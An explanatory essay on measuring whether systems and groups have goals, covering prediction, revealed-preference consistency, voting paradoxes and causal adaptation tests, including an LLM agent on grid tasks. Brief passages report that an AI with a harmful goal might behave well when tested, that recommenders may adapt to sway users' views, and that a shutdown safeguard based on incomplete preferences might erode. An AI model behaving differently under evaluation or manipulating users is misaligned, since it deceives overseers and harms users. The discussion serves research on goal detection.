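McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ascribe beliefs and a goal to a system using only how it would behave in response to any inputs. They represent both as a single imaginary environment that reacts to the system's actions and sometimes produces a success signal that the system can't see. An observer may ascribe these beliefs and this goal if no other behaviour would have a better chance of at least one success in that environment.

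McGregor and colleagues prove that, under this definition, an observer can always update the ascribed beliefs as if the goal had not yet been achieved. Suppose a stranded hiker radios for help and cannot hear replies. There is a 90% chance that the first channel works, and if it doesn't, the second one will. After calling once on the first channel, the hiker should switch to the second, because another call matters only if the first one failed, and in that case only the second channel can help. The hiker therefore acts as if certain that the first call failed, even though it probably succeeded.

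McGregor and colleagues' framework doesn't identify the best of the ascriptions it permits. It permits some goal for every system, including the trivial goal of doing exactly what the system does. They see this as a challenge for attempts to identify agents by their behaviour, such as that of Orseau and colleagues. Considering only a few goals, chosen in advance, largely meets the challenge. The framework can be used to rule out incoherent combinations of beliefs and goals, and the prediction test can then be used to choose among the rest.

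### Behaviour that is optimal by accident

The rock that happens to fit a pipe is a problem for both formulas. Suppose an observer checks the rock ten times and finds that it has stayed put every time, when it could also have shifted in any of three directions. The observer counts these as four possible actions and considers only one goal, blocking the pipe. The formula of Orseau and colleagues then gives an agent likelihood of 1/11 and a device likelihood of 1/286, so it assigns a probability of 0.96 to the rock being an agent. After 100 checks, that probability is above 0.999.

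The device description "stays put, with occasional slips" partly fixes this, because it has the same likelihood as the goal and so brings the goal's probability down to 0.5. The goal-directedness score similarly depends on how many options the observer thinks the rock has. The score is ln 1 = 0 if the observer recognises that the rock has only one option, but the maximum if the observer imagines four.

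Watching the rock for longer will not break the tie, but the adaptation test of Kenton and colleagues will.

### How specific the goal is

Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese. The same question arises for every goal, because observers can always add another condition. A tennis player who wins might have wanted just to win, or to win by a certain margin.

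This makes it hard to say which goal a system has, but not necessarily whether it has one. Suppose each of the robot's four goals comes in 250 versions that imply the same moves. Each version starts with a probability of 1/1,000, but the 250 versions of the successful goal add up to 1/4, so the agent likelihood is still 1/1,320 even though the observer doesn't know which version is right.

Uncertainty about which version of a goal is right matters when the versions predict different behaviour in a case that someone cares about. A tennis coach who wants to know whether a player will ease off when well ahead should watch matches in which the player is well ahead, and should not claim to know if there have been none.

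### Whether the measure is objective

The examples above support Rajcic and Søgaard's claim that the result of a measurement depends on the observer's model. Changing the device description changed the probability that the robot was an agent from 0.68 to 0.5, and Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective. How well a given model predicts is still an objective fact, as Dennett holds, but a score is uninformative unless whoever reports it states the goals, options and rival descriptions used to calculate it. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as tools with stated assumptions.

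Two experiments looked for signs of goals in a system's internals, which might seem more objective than judging by behaviour. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* describes training copies of a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, to predict either every token (a short piece of text) in maths solutions or just a few. It treats training on few tokens as a stand-in for goal-directedness, and reports that a classifier could partly tell the copies apart by their internal activity, even on a different dataset. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks and found that a classifier could not tell from the networks' weights which task each had learned. They conclude that a goal has no unique signature, since systems can implement it in many ways. However, training on few tokens is not the same as having a goal, and raw weights can hide a difference that shows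 up in a network's activity, so neither experiment shows whether goals can be identified from a system's internals.

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that interaction makes the problem intractable. They imagine two mice that see each other's moves while deciding where to go. If one heads away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each decision depends on the other, so the causal graph contains a loop, and the standard calculations for a single agent no longer work. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

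This is a strong objection to calculating every member's goal exactly. It is a weaker objection to the claim that a group has a goal, because an observer can treat the members' reactions to one another as internal to the group and predict only what the group does. Recording moves in the order they happen also removes many loops, since each mouse can then respond only to what the other has already done. The calculation may still be too large to do exactly.

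Rajcic and Søgaard instead recommend realistic simulations in which researchers watch how agents behave together. These provide good evidence, but people will still need a description of a goal or a mechanism to predict what happens in situations nobody simulated.

### What must be redefined for a group

Both formulas assume a single system that receives observations and chooses actions. Before applying either to a group, an investigator has to specify the group's actions, options and observations, what would be best for it to do, and the rival description.

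The test should usually score joint actions. For example, suppose two mice start in the middle of a corridor with a piece of cheese at each end. They always go in opposite directions, and which of them goes left varies at random. Each mouse goes left half the time, so an observer who scores them separately can't predict either one better than chance. But the pair has four possible joint moves and makes only the two that secure both pieces. A model based on that goal gives each of these two moves a probability of 1/2, compared with 1/4 by chance, so the pair scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

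The number of joint moves grows quickly with the number of robots. Ten robots with four moves each have more than a million possible joint moves, so almost any regularity in their behaviour will beat chance by a wide margin. The investigator could instead record only a summary, such as how many robots end up in each room. Because the choice of summary changes the number of options, and therefore the score, it is best to make it before seeing the results.

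It is also unclear what a group observes. If one mouse can smell the cheese but can't signal to the other, an investigator who works out the best joint move from everything either mouse knows will underrate the pair. The investigator should work out the best move the members could achieve with the information each has and the signals they can exchange.

Finally, testing for a group goal requires a different rival description. For a single robot, the rival was a list of responses to inputs. For a group, it should usually be a description of members who each pursue their own goals. This still counts as a device description of the group because it mentions no goal of the group's own. For example, the two mice may have split up because each wanted a piece of cheese to itself. To distinguish this from a shared goal, the investigator needs a case where the two explanations predict different behaviour,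 such as a corridor where both pieces can be reached only if one mouse holds a door open and goes hungry.

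## Testing whether a group's choices are consistent

The prediction test scores one proposed goal at a time, so an observer with no particular goal to propose can use the consistency test instead. If no stable ranking of outcomes could explain all of a system's choices, no single goal guided them all. Economists developed the test to study shoppers, but it works the same way for a club, a company or a couple, as long as the observer knows each choice and its alternatives.

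### What purchases reveal

Someone who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another reveals a preference for the basket they bought. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, a buyer who picks basket X when Y is affordable must never pick Y when X is affordable.

Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, gives an example of a buyer who breaks the axiom. With the quantities multiplied by ten, and fruit as the goods, it looks like this:

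| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an apple | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Price of an orange | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Basket bought | 4 apples, 8 oranges | 10 apples |
| Cost | $10 | $10 |
| Cost of the other week's basket | $5 | $8 |

Each week, the buyer could have bought the other basket for less money. The choice in week 1 therefore reveals a preference for the mixed basket over the apples, and the choice in week 2 reveals the opposite preference.

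This is a contradiction only if more fruit is better than less. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that without an assumption like this, a constant utility function fits any purchases, just as it fits whatever a stone does.

A buyer can also be inconsistent without reversing any single choice, by revealing a preference for X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out these longer cycles too. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases satisfy the generalised axiom if and only if some utility function that rises with the quantity of every good explains them all. Andrews (2026) concludes in *Revealed Rationality* that once a system's choices satisfy the axiom, no further test of the same choices can show that they are irrational in this sense.

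Real purchase records often violate the axiom, so Afriat also proposed an index from 0 to 1 that measures how close the choices come to satisfying it. Consistent choices score 1. To calculate the index, the observer counts a purchase as evidence against another basket only if that basket cost no more than a given fraction of what the buyer spent. The index is the fraction below which the contradictions disappear. In the example, the rejected basket cost 50% of the spending in week 1 and 80% in week 2. Below 0.8, the week 2 purchase no longer counts as evidence and nothing contradicts week 1, so the index is 0.8.

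Economists often take a score of 0.8 to mean that the buyer wasted 20% of their income. Echenique objects that no utility function fits the purchases, so it is unclear what the buyer could have achieved more cheaply. If the aim was just to get those two baskets, the buyer could have bought each one in the other week and spent $13 in total instead of $20, which would make the waste 35%.

The index has another weakness that matters more for groups. Echenique imagines two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each have two conflicting sets of tastes. Bob switches between his every period, while Alice acts on her second set only once in ten periods. Both score 0.8. A club whose treasurer makes nine purchases out of ten could therefore score the same as a club in which two members with opposite tastes take turns, although the first club is much closer to having one set of preferences. The Houtman–Maks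 index, one of several alternatives listed in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), would distinguish the two clubs because it measures how many of the choices are consistent with one another. Alice's choices become consistent after dropping one purchase in ten, and Bob's after dropping five.

A high score may also just mean that the test was easy. If a club always spent its whole budget, and that budget grew every week while prices stayed the same, no purchases could contradict one another. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* tested GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, with 25 decisions in each of four areas (risk, time, social preferences and food). GPT-3.5's average index was above 0.997 in every area, higher than people score in comparable experiments. But Andrews notes that the decisions involved only two goods and relatively few budgets, and suggests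 that richer tests might catch more violations.

### A voting cycle and how to exploit it

A group can be inconsistent even if every member is consistent. Suppose a club owns one painting and votes by majority on whether to swap it for another. Its three members rank the paintings A, B and C as follows:

| Member | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cleo | C | A | B |

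Ana and Cleo prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cleo prefer C to A. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle.

A dealer who knows this can keep taking the club's money. Suppose the club owns A, and the dealer offers to swap it for C for a fee of $3, which the members split equally. Ben and Cleo vote yes if getting the painting they prefer is worth more than $1 to each of them. The dealer then offers B for C at the same price, and Ana and Ben vote yes. Finally, the dealer offers A for B at the same price, and Ana and Cleo vote yes. The club owns A again but has paid $9, so each member is $3 poorer despite having won two of the three votes.

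The three votes don't violate the weak axiom, because the club never reverses its choice between the same two paintings. They do violate the generalised axiom, because they form a cycle. They would also violate the weak axiom if the club had to choose from all three paintings at once, because each painting loses a majority vote to one of the others.

The dealer's scheme depends on members voting on each swap without thinking about the next, and anyone who remembered the first round could stop it. Cycles may also be uncommon in small groups. If each of three members is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings of three paintings, only 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, which is less than 6%. A three-member club that chooses consistently among three paintings has therefore passed only an easy test. The chance of a cycle rises with the number of options, so an observer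 can make the test harder by offering more paintings.

### A committee that nobody can exploit

If the coherence arguments for expected utility held for groups, anyone who saw that nobody managed to drain a group's resources could infer that the group had a utility function. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gave a counterexample in *Why Subagents?* (2019).

Two people share a pizza and change it only if they both agree. One cares only about having pepperoni, and the other only about having mushrooms. If they have a pepperoni pizza, they turn down a mushroom one, and vice versa. They would swap either for a pizza with both toppings.

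No series of swaps can leave this committee with its original pizza and less money, because each member vetoes any swap that would leave them worse off. Yet the committee has no complete ranking, since it neither prefers one topping to the other nor is indifferent between them. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to either pizza would make the committee prefer that one. But the member who wants pepperoni would still veto a mushroom pizza that came with a dollar.

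The weak axiom gives a misleading result here. If the committee keeps pepperoni on Monday when it could have had mushroom, and keeps mushroom on Tuesday when it could have had pepperoni, the axiom treats this as a reversal, even though nobody could profit from it. Observers should therefore record what a group already had when it chose, as well as what was on offer.

Wentworth argued that any system with a finite number of options and no cycles in its preferences behaves like a committee of this kind. He applied this argument mainly to financial markets, which are hard to exploit but have no utility function in general.

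### Whether the members would keep their vetoes

Four years later, *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) withdrew part of this argument. In its example, John and David share a pizza and can each veto a change. Three of the toppings are worth the following to them:

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. Treating disagreement as indifference doesn't produce a utility function, because anchovy would have to be as good as mushroom and as good as pepperoni, even though pepperoni is better than mushroom.

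The vetoes can leave both of them worse off. Suppose a coin toss decides whether they start with mushroom or anchovy. If they start with mushroom, someone will offer them anchovy, and John will veto it. If they start with anchovy, someone will offer them pepperoni, and David will veto it. They keep whichever pizza they started with, so David's average utility is 2 and John's is 1.5. If they instead sign a contract before the toss to give up both vetoes, they will end up with anchovy or pepperoni, and David's average will rise to 2.5 and John's to 2.

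The contract has to be fair to both. If they started with anchovy three times out of four, giving up his veto altogether would leave David worse off. Instead, he can give it up at random, a third of the time. They then end up with anchovy as often as before, and the only change is that pepperoni replaces mushroom. Each gains 0.25 on average.

*Why Not Subagents?* concludes that groups like this have an incentive to sign contracts until a single utility function describes their choices, but it also lists weaknesses in the argument. John and David might disagree about which offers are likely, and then they may not find a contract that appeals to both. The argument also assumes that they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Finally, the contract has to be enforced, because John will want to break it if they start with mushroom.

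The disagreement is partly about which kind of efficiency a group is supposed to have. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* distinguishes weak efficiency, where nobody can drain the group's resources, from strong efficiency, where the group takes every certain gain. The pizza committee is weakly efficient without a contract but needs a contract to be strongly efficient.

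The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a more basic objection. He argues that there are no coherence theorems, meaning theorems which show that anyone who fails to maximise expected utility is liable to use a dominated strategy. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows only that preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms. It isn't about dominated strategies. One of the axioms is completeness, which requires a preference or indifference between any two options, and the veto committee doesn't satisfy it. Another candidate, the complete class theorem, does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness.

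Some philosophers try to show that incomplete preferences are exploitable too. Suppose John and David toss a coin whenever they disagree. They might swap pepperoni for anchovy and then anchovy for mushroom, ending up with a pizza that both like less than the one they had. Thornley replies that they could avoid this by following a rule never to choose anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. After giving up pepperoni, they would refuse mushroom. The rule never makes them act against a preference, provided that their definite preferences are transitive, they know which trades are coming, and they can plan ahead.

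Both arguments can be right, because Thornley's rule protects a group from losses but doesn't guarantee gains like those from the pizza contract. A real group is more likely to develop a single ranking if its members can make binding agreements before they know who will benefit. Thornley has also proposed using incomplete preferences to make AI systems easier to shut down. If the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* holds, such systems would have an incentive to complete their preferences, and the safeguard might not last.

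### Groups that reason from premises

Groups also have to agree on what is true. In the theory of group agency that List developed with the philosopher Philip Pettit, a group is an agent if, like an individual, it has beliefs and aims and can act on them. A group can hardly act on its judgments if they contradict each other, and majority voting can easily produce contradictions.

Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) describes three judges deciding whether to grant a retrial. The law requires a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the appellant to confess.

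| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 3 | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority rejects each of the two grounds for a retrial, and a majority still favours a retrial. This is called the discursive dilemma. The court can vote on the conclusion and grant a retrial that its findings don't support, or it can vote on each ground separately and refuse a retrial that most judges favour.

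In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) explain that the dilemma illustrates a general impossibility theorem they had proved two years earlier. When questions are logically connected in this way, no procedure that meets three modest conditions always turns members' judgments into consistent group judgments. The procedure must work for any consistent views the members might hold, give every member equal weight, and decide each question only from members' answers to that question, using the same rule for every question.

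A group can be consistent if it gives up one of these conditions, and which one it gives up affects what an observer can say about its goals. If it gives up equal weight and lets one member decide everything, its judgments are that member's.

*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) shows that a group can also avoid the problem if its members can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. If the group has an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the member in the middle. The three judges can't line up like this, because Judges 1 and 2 would have to stand at opposite ends, and both favour a retrial while Judge 3, between them, does not. When a group can line up, its consistency is no evidence of a separate group goal, because an observer could predict its judgments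 just as well by asking the person in the middle.

A group can vote on premises and accept whatever follows from them. Such a group does not decide every question in the same way, and it can hold views that most, or even all, of its members reject. Suppose there were three possible grounds for a retrial, and each of three judges accepted a different one. All three would favour a retrial, but each ground would lose by two votes to one, so the court would refuse. Someone could predict this decision by treating the court as reasoning from its own findings, but not by polling the judges on the retrial.

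*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* describes an individualist objection by the philosopher Manuel Velasquez. He argues that actions always originate in a corporation's members. In his view, the corporation shapes its members' intentions and carries them out, but only people have minds and can literally have intentions. A group has them only in an "as-if" sense. Like Moen's objection, this one does not challenge the predictive reading.

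Strategic voting is a more serious problem for prediction. Judge 1 wants a retrial and can see that the court is about to refuse one. Judge 1 can get the retrial by falsely voting that the confession was forced, which creates a majority for that premise. An observer who treated the court as a single reasoner would predict a refusal. To predict the retrial, the observer would have to know what Judge 1 wanted and how the others were going to vote. This supports Moen's view that analysing how members interact can explain what we miss when we describe the group as an agent. How much strategic voting matters depends on whether members care more about the outcome or about voting honestly on each question.

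### Couples and people who live alone

Economists have often treated a household as one person with one utility function. In *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, Browning and Chiappori (1998) tested this assumption with Canadian surveys of household spending.

For their test, they looked at how prices affect demand. Suppose bus fares go up by ten cents, and a household gets just enough extra money to make up for it. If the household then buys one more litre of petrol a week, a ten-cent rise in the price of a litre, with similar compensation, should lead it to take one more bus trip a week. For small price changes, spending that comes from a single utility function always has this symmetry.

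The data did not reject symmetry for people living alone, but did reject it for two-person households. Browning and Chiappori also rejected the hypothesis that couples pool their incomes, under which a couple's spending would depend on their total income but not on which partner received it.

They then tried the weaker assumption that couples spend efficiently, meaning that no other way of spending the budget would make one partner better off without making the other worse off. An efficient couple acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the partners' utilities, with weights that reflect how much say each partner has. If the weights never changed, the sum would be a single utility function and symmetry would hold. But a pay rise or a price change can give one partner more say, and the couple then maximises a different sum. Symmetry can then fail, though only in a limited way, because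 with two people there is only one balance of power to shift. None of the tests rejected these limits for couples.

So at any given set of prices, couples may choose so that neither partner could gain without the other losing, and still not have one stable goal. In terms of the pizza example, they seem not to have signed a contract that fixes each partner's weight in advance. If a government switched a family benefit from one partner to the other, an observer who ascribed a single goal to the household would expect its spending to stay the same, but the study suggests that it could change.

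Failing to reject an assumption doesn't prove it, since noisy data can hide a violation. The study estimated patterns across many households, so it doesn't show that any particular couple is inconsistent.

### Many goals can fit the same choices

Inconsistent choices are evidence against a single stable goal, but the observer first has to check that the group was not just keeping what it had. Consistent choices are weaker evidence for such a goal. Andrews notes that many utility functions can fit the same finite set of choices, and that a system can satisfy every axiom of expected utility while having terrible beliefs and preferences. In one study Andrews cites, larger language models mostly satisfied these axioms but sometimes had objectionable goals.

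A group's choices can be perfectly consistent with a goal that no one has. For example, the 100 drivers who choose between the ring road and the bridge behave as if they were minimising a certain sum. Each car on the ring road adds 20 minutes to the sum, and each car on the bridge adds the time it would have taken if the cars had joined one at a time: a fifth of a minute for the first, two-fifths for the second, and so on. Whenever a driver changes route to save time, the sum falls by exactly the time the driver saves. The traffic would go on behaving as if it were minimising the sum if the city changed the speed of either route. Yet no driver has ever thought about the sum, and minimising it doesn't minimise total travel time.

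This goal passes the consistency test, but the rule "cars shift to whichever route is quicker" makes the same predictions more simply. The observer also can't learn from consistency alone whether the drivers would start to cooperate if they could. Two goals that fit every choice so far can differ only in their predictions about choices the system hasn't yet faced, so the observer has to change the system's situation to tell them apart.

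## Testing whether the system adapts when its situation is changed

The adaptation test is whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The test grew out of the older idea that a system with a goal keeps heading for that goal after a disturbance.

### Persistence and plasticity

In the 1940s, engineers were building machines that seemed to pursue a target much as an animal does. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) describes how philosophers then tried to say what such machines and animals have in common without mentioning minds. Their answer was that both are plastic and persistent. A system is plastic if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent if it corrects for disturbances along the way. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) gives the example of a homing torpedo.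 It is plastic because it finds its target ship whether it is launched from the south or the west, and persistent because, if the noise of passing whales draws it off course, it turns back towards the ship once they have gone.

Lee and McShea measure persistence by how much more often than chance something moves towards the goal. Their measure of plasticity depends on how much longer its path is than the most direct one. They tried both measures on bacteria swimming towards a chemical and on a person following a heat gradient, and argue that the two properties come in degrees and are partly independent. They are right not to set a threshold for having a goal, because a marble in a bowl is also plastic and persistent. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and rolls back after a push.

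Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* considers several ways of excluding the marble, most of which build on a proposal by the philosopher Ernest Nagel. One is to require at least two independent forces that bring the system back. The marble has only gravity, but a steel pendulum hanging above a magnet has two, and nobody thinks the magnet gives it a goal. Requiring the forces to be coordinated excludes the pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles that keep a mammal's blood at about 90% water, since each responds to the blood and not to the other. Nagel also suggested that the system's own structure must bring about the balance, as when a governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The marble passes this test too, because it returns to the bottom only if the bowl has sides.

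Bedau blames these failures on trying to define goals without mentioning what is good. That may be right about what people mean by "goal", but it doesn't help with prediction, because we can't work out where the marble will roll from whether it is good for the marble to lie at the bottom.

### Optimizing systems

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint takes the opposite approach and includes the marble. He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states to a much smaller set of target states, and still does so after a disturbance. A ball in a valley qualifies. So does a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting a guess, because it still ends up at 1.414 if someone overwrites the guess while it is running. A satellite does not qualify, because a nudge puts it into a new orbit and it stays there. A bottle cap does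 not qualify either, because it keeps water in but does not bring back water that has escaped.

Flint treats the difference between a ball rolling into a valley and something more purposeful as a matter of degree. Suppose a robot must get the ball to the bottom of the valley. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, the ball alone will stop there, but the robot can lift it over. The robot is also easy to retarget, since changing a few bits in its memory could make it carry the ball uphill, whereas no change that small would make the ball roll somewhere else.

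This definition suits distributed systems because it doesn't require any one part to do the optimizing. A tree grows back after someone cuts off a branch, although no part of the tree directs the rest. But a ball also qualifies, so showing that a market is an optimizing system would not be enough to justify ascribing a goal to it. Kenton and colleagues add that the definition doesn't specify which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which is its surroundings.

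Pushing the marble or tilting the bowl changes where the marble is or where it goes, but it still follows the same rule, which is to roll downhill. Testing for adaptation means checking whether the rule changes.

### Changes that a system can learn about

Kenton and colleagues turn the test into a procedure and illustrate it with a mouse on ice. The mouse starts on the middle square of three, and one of the outer squares has cheese on it. The mouse can go left or right, but it sometimes slips and ends up on the opposite side.

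The procedure uses object variables, which record what happens on a single run. Each has a mechanism variable, which sets how the object variable depends on its direct causes.

| Object variable | Mechanism variable |
|---|---|
| Which way the mouse tries to go | The mouse's policy |
| Where the mouse ends up | How slippery the ice is |
| Whether the mouse gets the cheese | How often the cheese is on the right |

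Putting the mouse on the left square once intervenes on an object variable, while permanently moving the cheese intervenes on a mechanism variable. Only interventions on mechanisms can reveal adaptation, because the mouse learns from earlier runs. The experimenter therefore has to wait until the mouse's behaviour settles before measuring the result. The test is quicker with people, because the experimenter can tell them what has changed.

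### Working through the mouse example

Suppose a move succeeds with probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are

going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30.

A mouse that wants cheese will therefore go right, but so will a mouse with a fixed habit of going right. To tell them apart, the experimenter changes 0.9 to 0.1 and leaves the ice alone. The two chances swap, so the first mouse goes left once it has learned about the change, while the second keeps going right.

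To find out whether one variable directly affects another, an experimenter changes the first, holds all the other variables fixed, and checks whether the second responds. If it does, the experimenter draws an arrow between them. The table shows why changing one variable at a time matters.

| Change | Move succeeds | Cheese on the right | Going right yields cheese | Going left yields cheese | Best move |
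|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Cheese moved | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Ice more slippery | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Cheese moved less often | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Right |

If the experimenter changes both the ice and the cheese, the effects cancel out and even a mouse that wants cheese keeps going right. A change can also be too small to alter the best move, as the last row shows. So an unchanged policy is evidence against a goal only if a system with that goal would have had a reason to change its policy.

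The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese, so the experimenter still has to find out which of them matters to the mouse for its own sake. The experimenter can give the mouse cheese on half of the runs, wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. The experimenter can also put the mouse on a random square, whatever it chooses. If its policy then stops responding to where the cheese is, it had been responding because its choices affected whether it got cheese.

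Kenton and colleagues call an arrow between two mechanisms terminal if it remains when the first variable stops affecting anything else, but disappears when the second variable does. The arrow from the cheese to the policy is terminal, and the arrow from the ice is not. A terminal arrow runs from a goal to a decision, so here the goal is getting the cheese and the decision is whether to go left or right.

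A marble in a bowl does not adapt its behavior to reach a goal when its situation changes. If the proposed goal is to reach a red dot at the bottom, an experimenter can move the dot up the side, and the marble will still roll to the bottom, however many times the experiment is repeated. If the proposed goal is to get as low as possible, the experimenter can dig a deeper hollow on the far side of a ridge, and the marble will stay where it is.

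### When the procedure gives the wrong answer

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure identifies the right decisions and goals under certain assumptions. For example, every agent must respond optimally to each change and never switch between equally good policies for no reason.

The procedure also depends on the assumption that separate agents have separate goals. In one of the paper's examples, a robot helps a person by working out what the person wants. Both then pursue the same outcome, so the procedure wrongly labels them as one agent. When it finds a single agent in a distributed system, there may therefore be several agents with the same goal.

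The procedure can also miss an agent that benefits only because others know its policy. For example, a child may tidy a room because they know a parent will praise them for it. The praise comes after the tidying, so it has no effect on whether the parent gets a tidy room, and the procedure would not count praising as a decision.

Leaving out a variable can change the goal the procedure finds. If an experimenter varied the ice but did not record the cheese, the mouse would seem to want to be on the right-hand square. That goal would predict its behaviour well until someone moved the cheese.

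### What an observer misses by only watching

Knowing a system's goal and its past behaviour may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments and whose goal is for as many patients as possible to do well. In the past, treatment A worked for two patients in five and treatment B for three in five. Doctors now want to use the system for patients who also take a drug that improves their blood pressure.

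Bellot and colleagues describe two models of how the treatments work that both fit the past data exactly. Under one, B works for four in five patients on the drug and A for only one in five. Under the other, A works for four in five and B for two in five. An observer who doesn't know which model the system has learned can't rule out either treatment as its choice. In other cases, an observer can sometimes rule out certain choices, especially if the new condition was already common in the past data.

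The adaptation test can also reveal goals that don't appear in a diagram of a single run. Some researchers worried that content recommenders would push users towards extreme views to get more clicks. They proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers often build such models from past users' clicks. If recommendations began to sway people differently, the click data would change, which would change the model's predictions and then the recommender's policy. The recommender would be adapting to how it influences people, which counts as trying to influence them.

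In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how an AI agent responded to changes in its situation. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, navigate small grids that it could see in full. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent collected the key on every run. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, it still collected the key on 17% of runs. On grids with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, it collected the key 67% of the time.

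The drop from 100% to 17% is good evidence that the agent mostly treated the key as a means to an end. But it also seems to have been drawn to the key itself, since 75% of its mistakes on the grids without a door were moves towards the key. Someone who saw only the grids with a locked door couldn't have told the two motives apart. Rotating or reflecting the grids made no significant difference, so the agent wasn't responding to just any change in the layout.

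Adapting well is also evidence of what is inside a system. In 2024, Jon Richens and Tom Everitt of the Causal Incentives Working Group showed that a system needs a causal model to keep performing well as conditions change. Passing the test therefore gives some support to the literal reading, which requires the system to encode how things are.

### What the test costs

An experimenter must be able to intervene on every variable, often many times. Even if each of the mouse's six variables had only two settings, checking every arrow in every combination could take 6 × 2⁵ = 192 experiments. With ten object variables and their ten mechanisms, the same check could take more than ten million. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient methods exist, but these usually rely on further assumptions.

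The experimenter also has to choose the variables and label each one as an object or a mechanism. Kenton and colleagues advise using only variables the experimenter knows how to measure and change. This is easy for the position of a piece of cheese but hard for something like confidence in the economy.

A system can have a goal and still fail to adapt. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system may fail because the task is too hard for it. They add that a system with a harmful goal might behave well in a test because doing so serves that goal.

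Even a correct prediction about one change may not identify the goal. Tugby discusses a cat crouching at a mousehole where nothing emerges. The cat would chase a mouse if one appeared, so we might say it wants a mouse. But it would also go for a bowl of cream, and if its owner offered it salmon just as the mouse came out, it might ignore the mouse. Tugby doubts that any list of such conditions could fully define having a goal. Someone who only wants to predict the cat doesn't need a full definition, and can learn a lot by repeating the test without the salmon.

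Finally, the procedure only gives a yes-or-no answer. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, suggest also measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to how many kinds of change. A person who notices the cold puts on a coat, whereas a species may take many generations to grow warmer fur. To measure how well a system adapts, an experimenter can compare its results with the best possible ones. If a mouse goes left 80% of the time after the cheese moves, it gets the cheese with probability

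0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.62,

compared with 0.70 for the best policy and 0.30 for a mouse that never adapts. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on the definition by Kenton and colleagues but likewise divides adaptation into levels.

### Letting events do the intervening

Researchers can't rearrange a whole economy to see how it responds, but they can sometimes use natural experiments, in which an outside event changes one part of a large system.

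Suppose the 100 drivers who choose between the bridge and the ring road have a better bridge, which takes 15 minutes however many cars use it. The ring road still takes 20, and everyone takes the bridge. This is what they would do if the traffic as a whole minimised total travel time, but also if each driver simply took the quicker route. Then a storm damages the bridge, and for the next six months it takes one minute for every four cars on it. If each driver takes the quicker route, cars will leave the bridge until 80 remain and both routes take 20 minutes. If the traffic minimises total travel time, only 40 will remain, for a total of

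40 × 10 + 60 × 20 = 1,600 minutes,

compared with 2,000 if 80 remain.

Both descriptions predict that some cars will leave the bridge, so a planner who only checked whether the traffic responded would not learn whether it has a shared goal. A distributed system often changes just because its members adapt for their own reasons. The planner therefore has to work out in advance how large a change each description predicts.

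A natural experiment also has to last long enough for the system to learn about it. According to the blog post *A Clockwork Egg*, a strike closed some London Underground stations in February 2014, forcing some commuters to change their habits for three days. That is long enough to test whether a commuter can find another way to work, but too short to test whether the city would redesign its transport network. The commuters whose stations stayed open are a useful comparison, because anything else that changed that week, such as the weather, would have affected them too.

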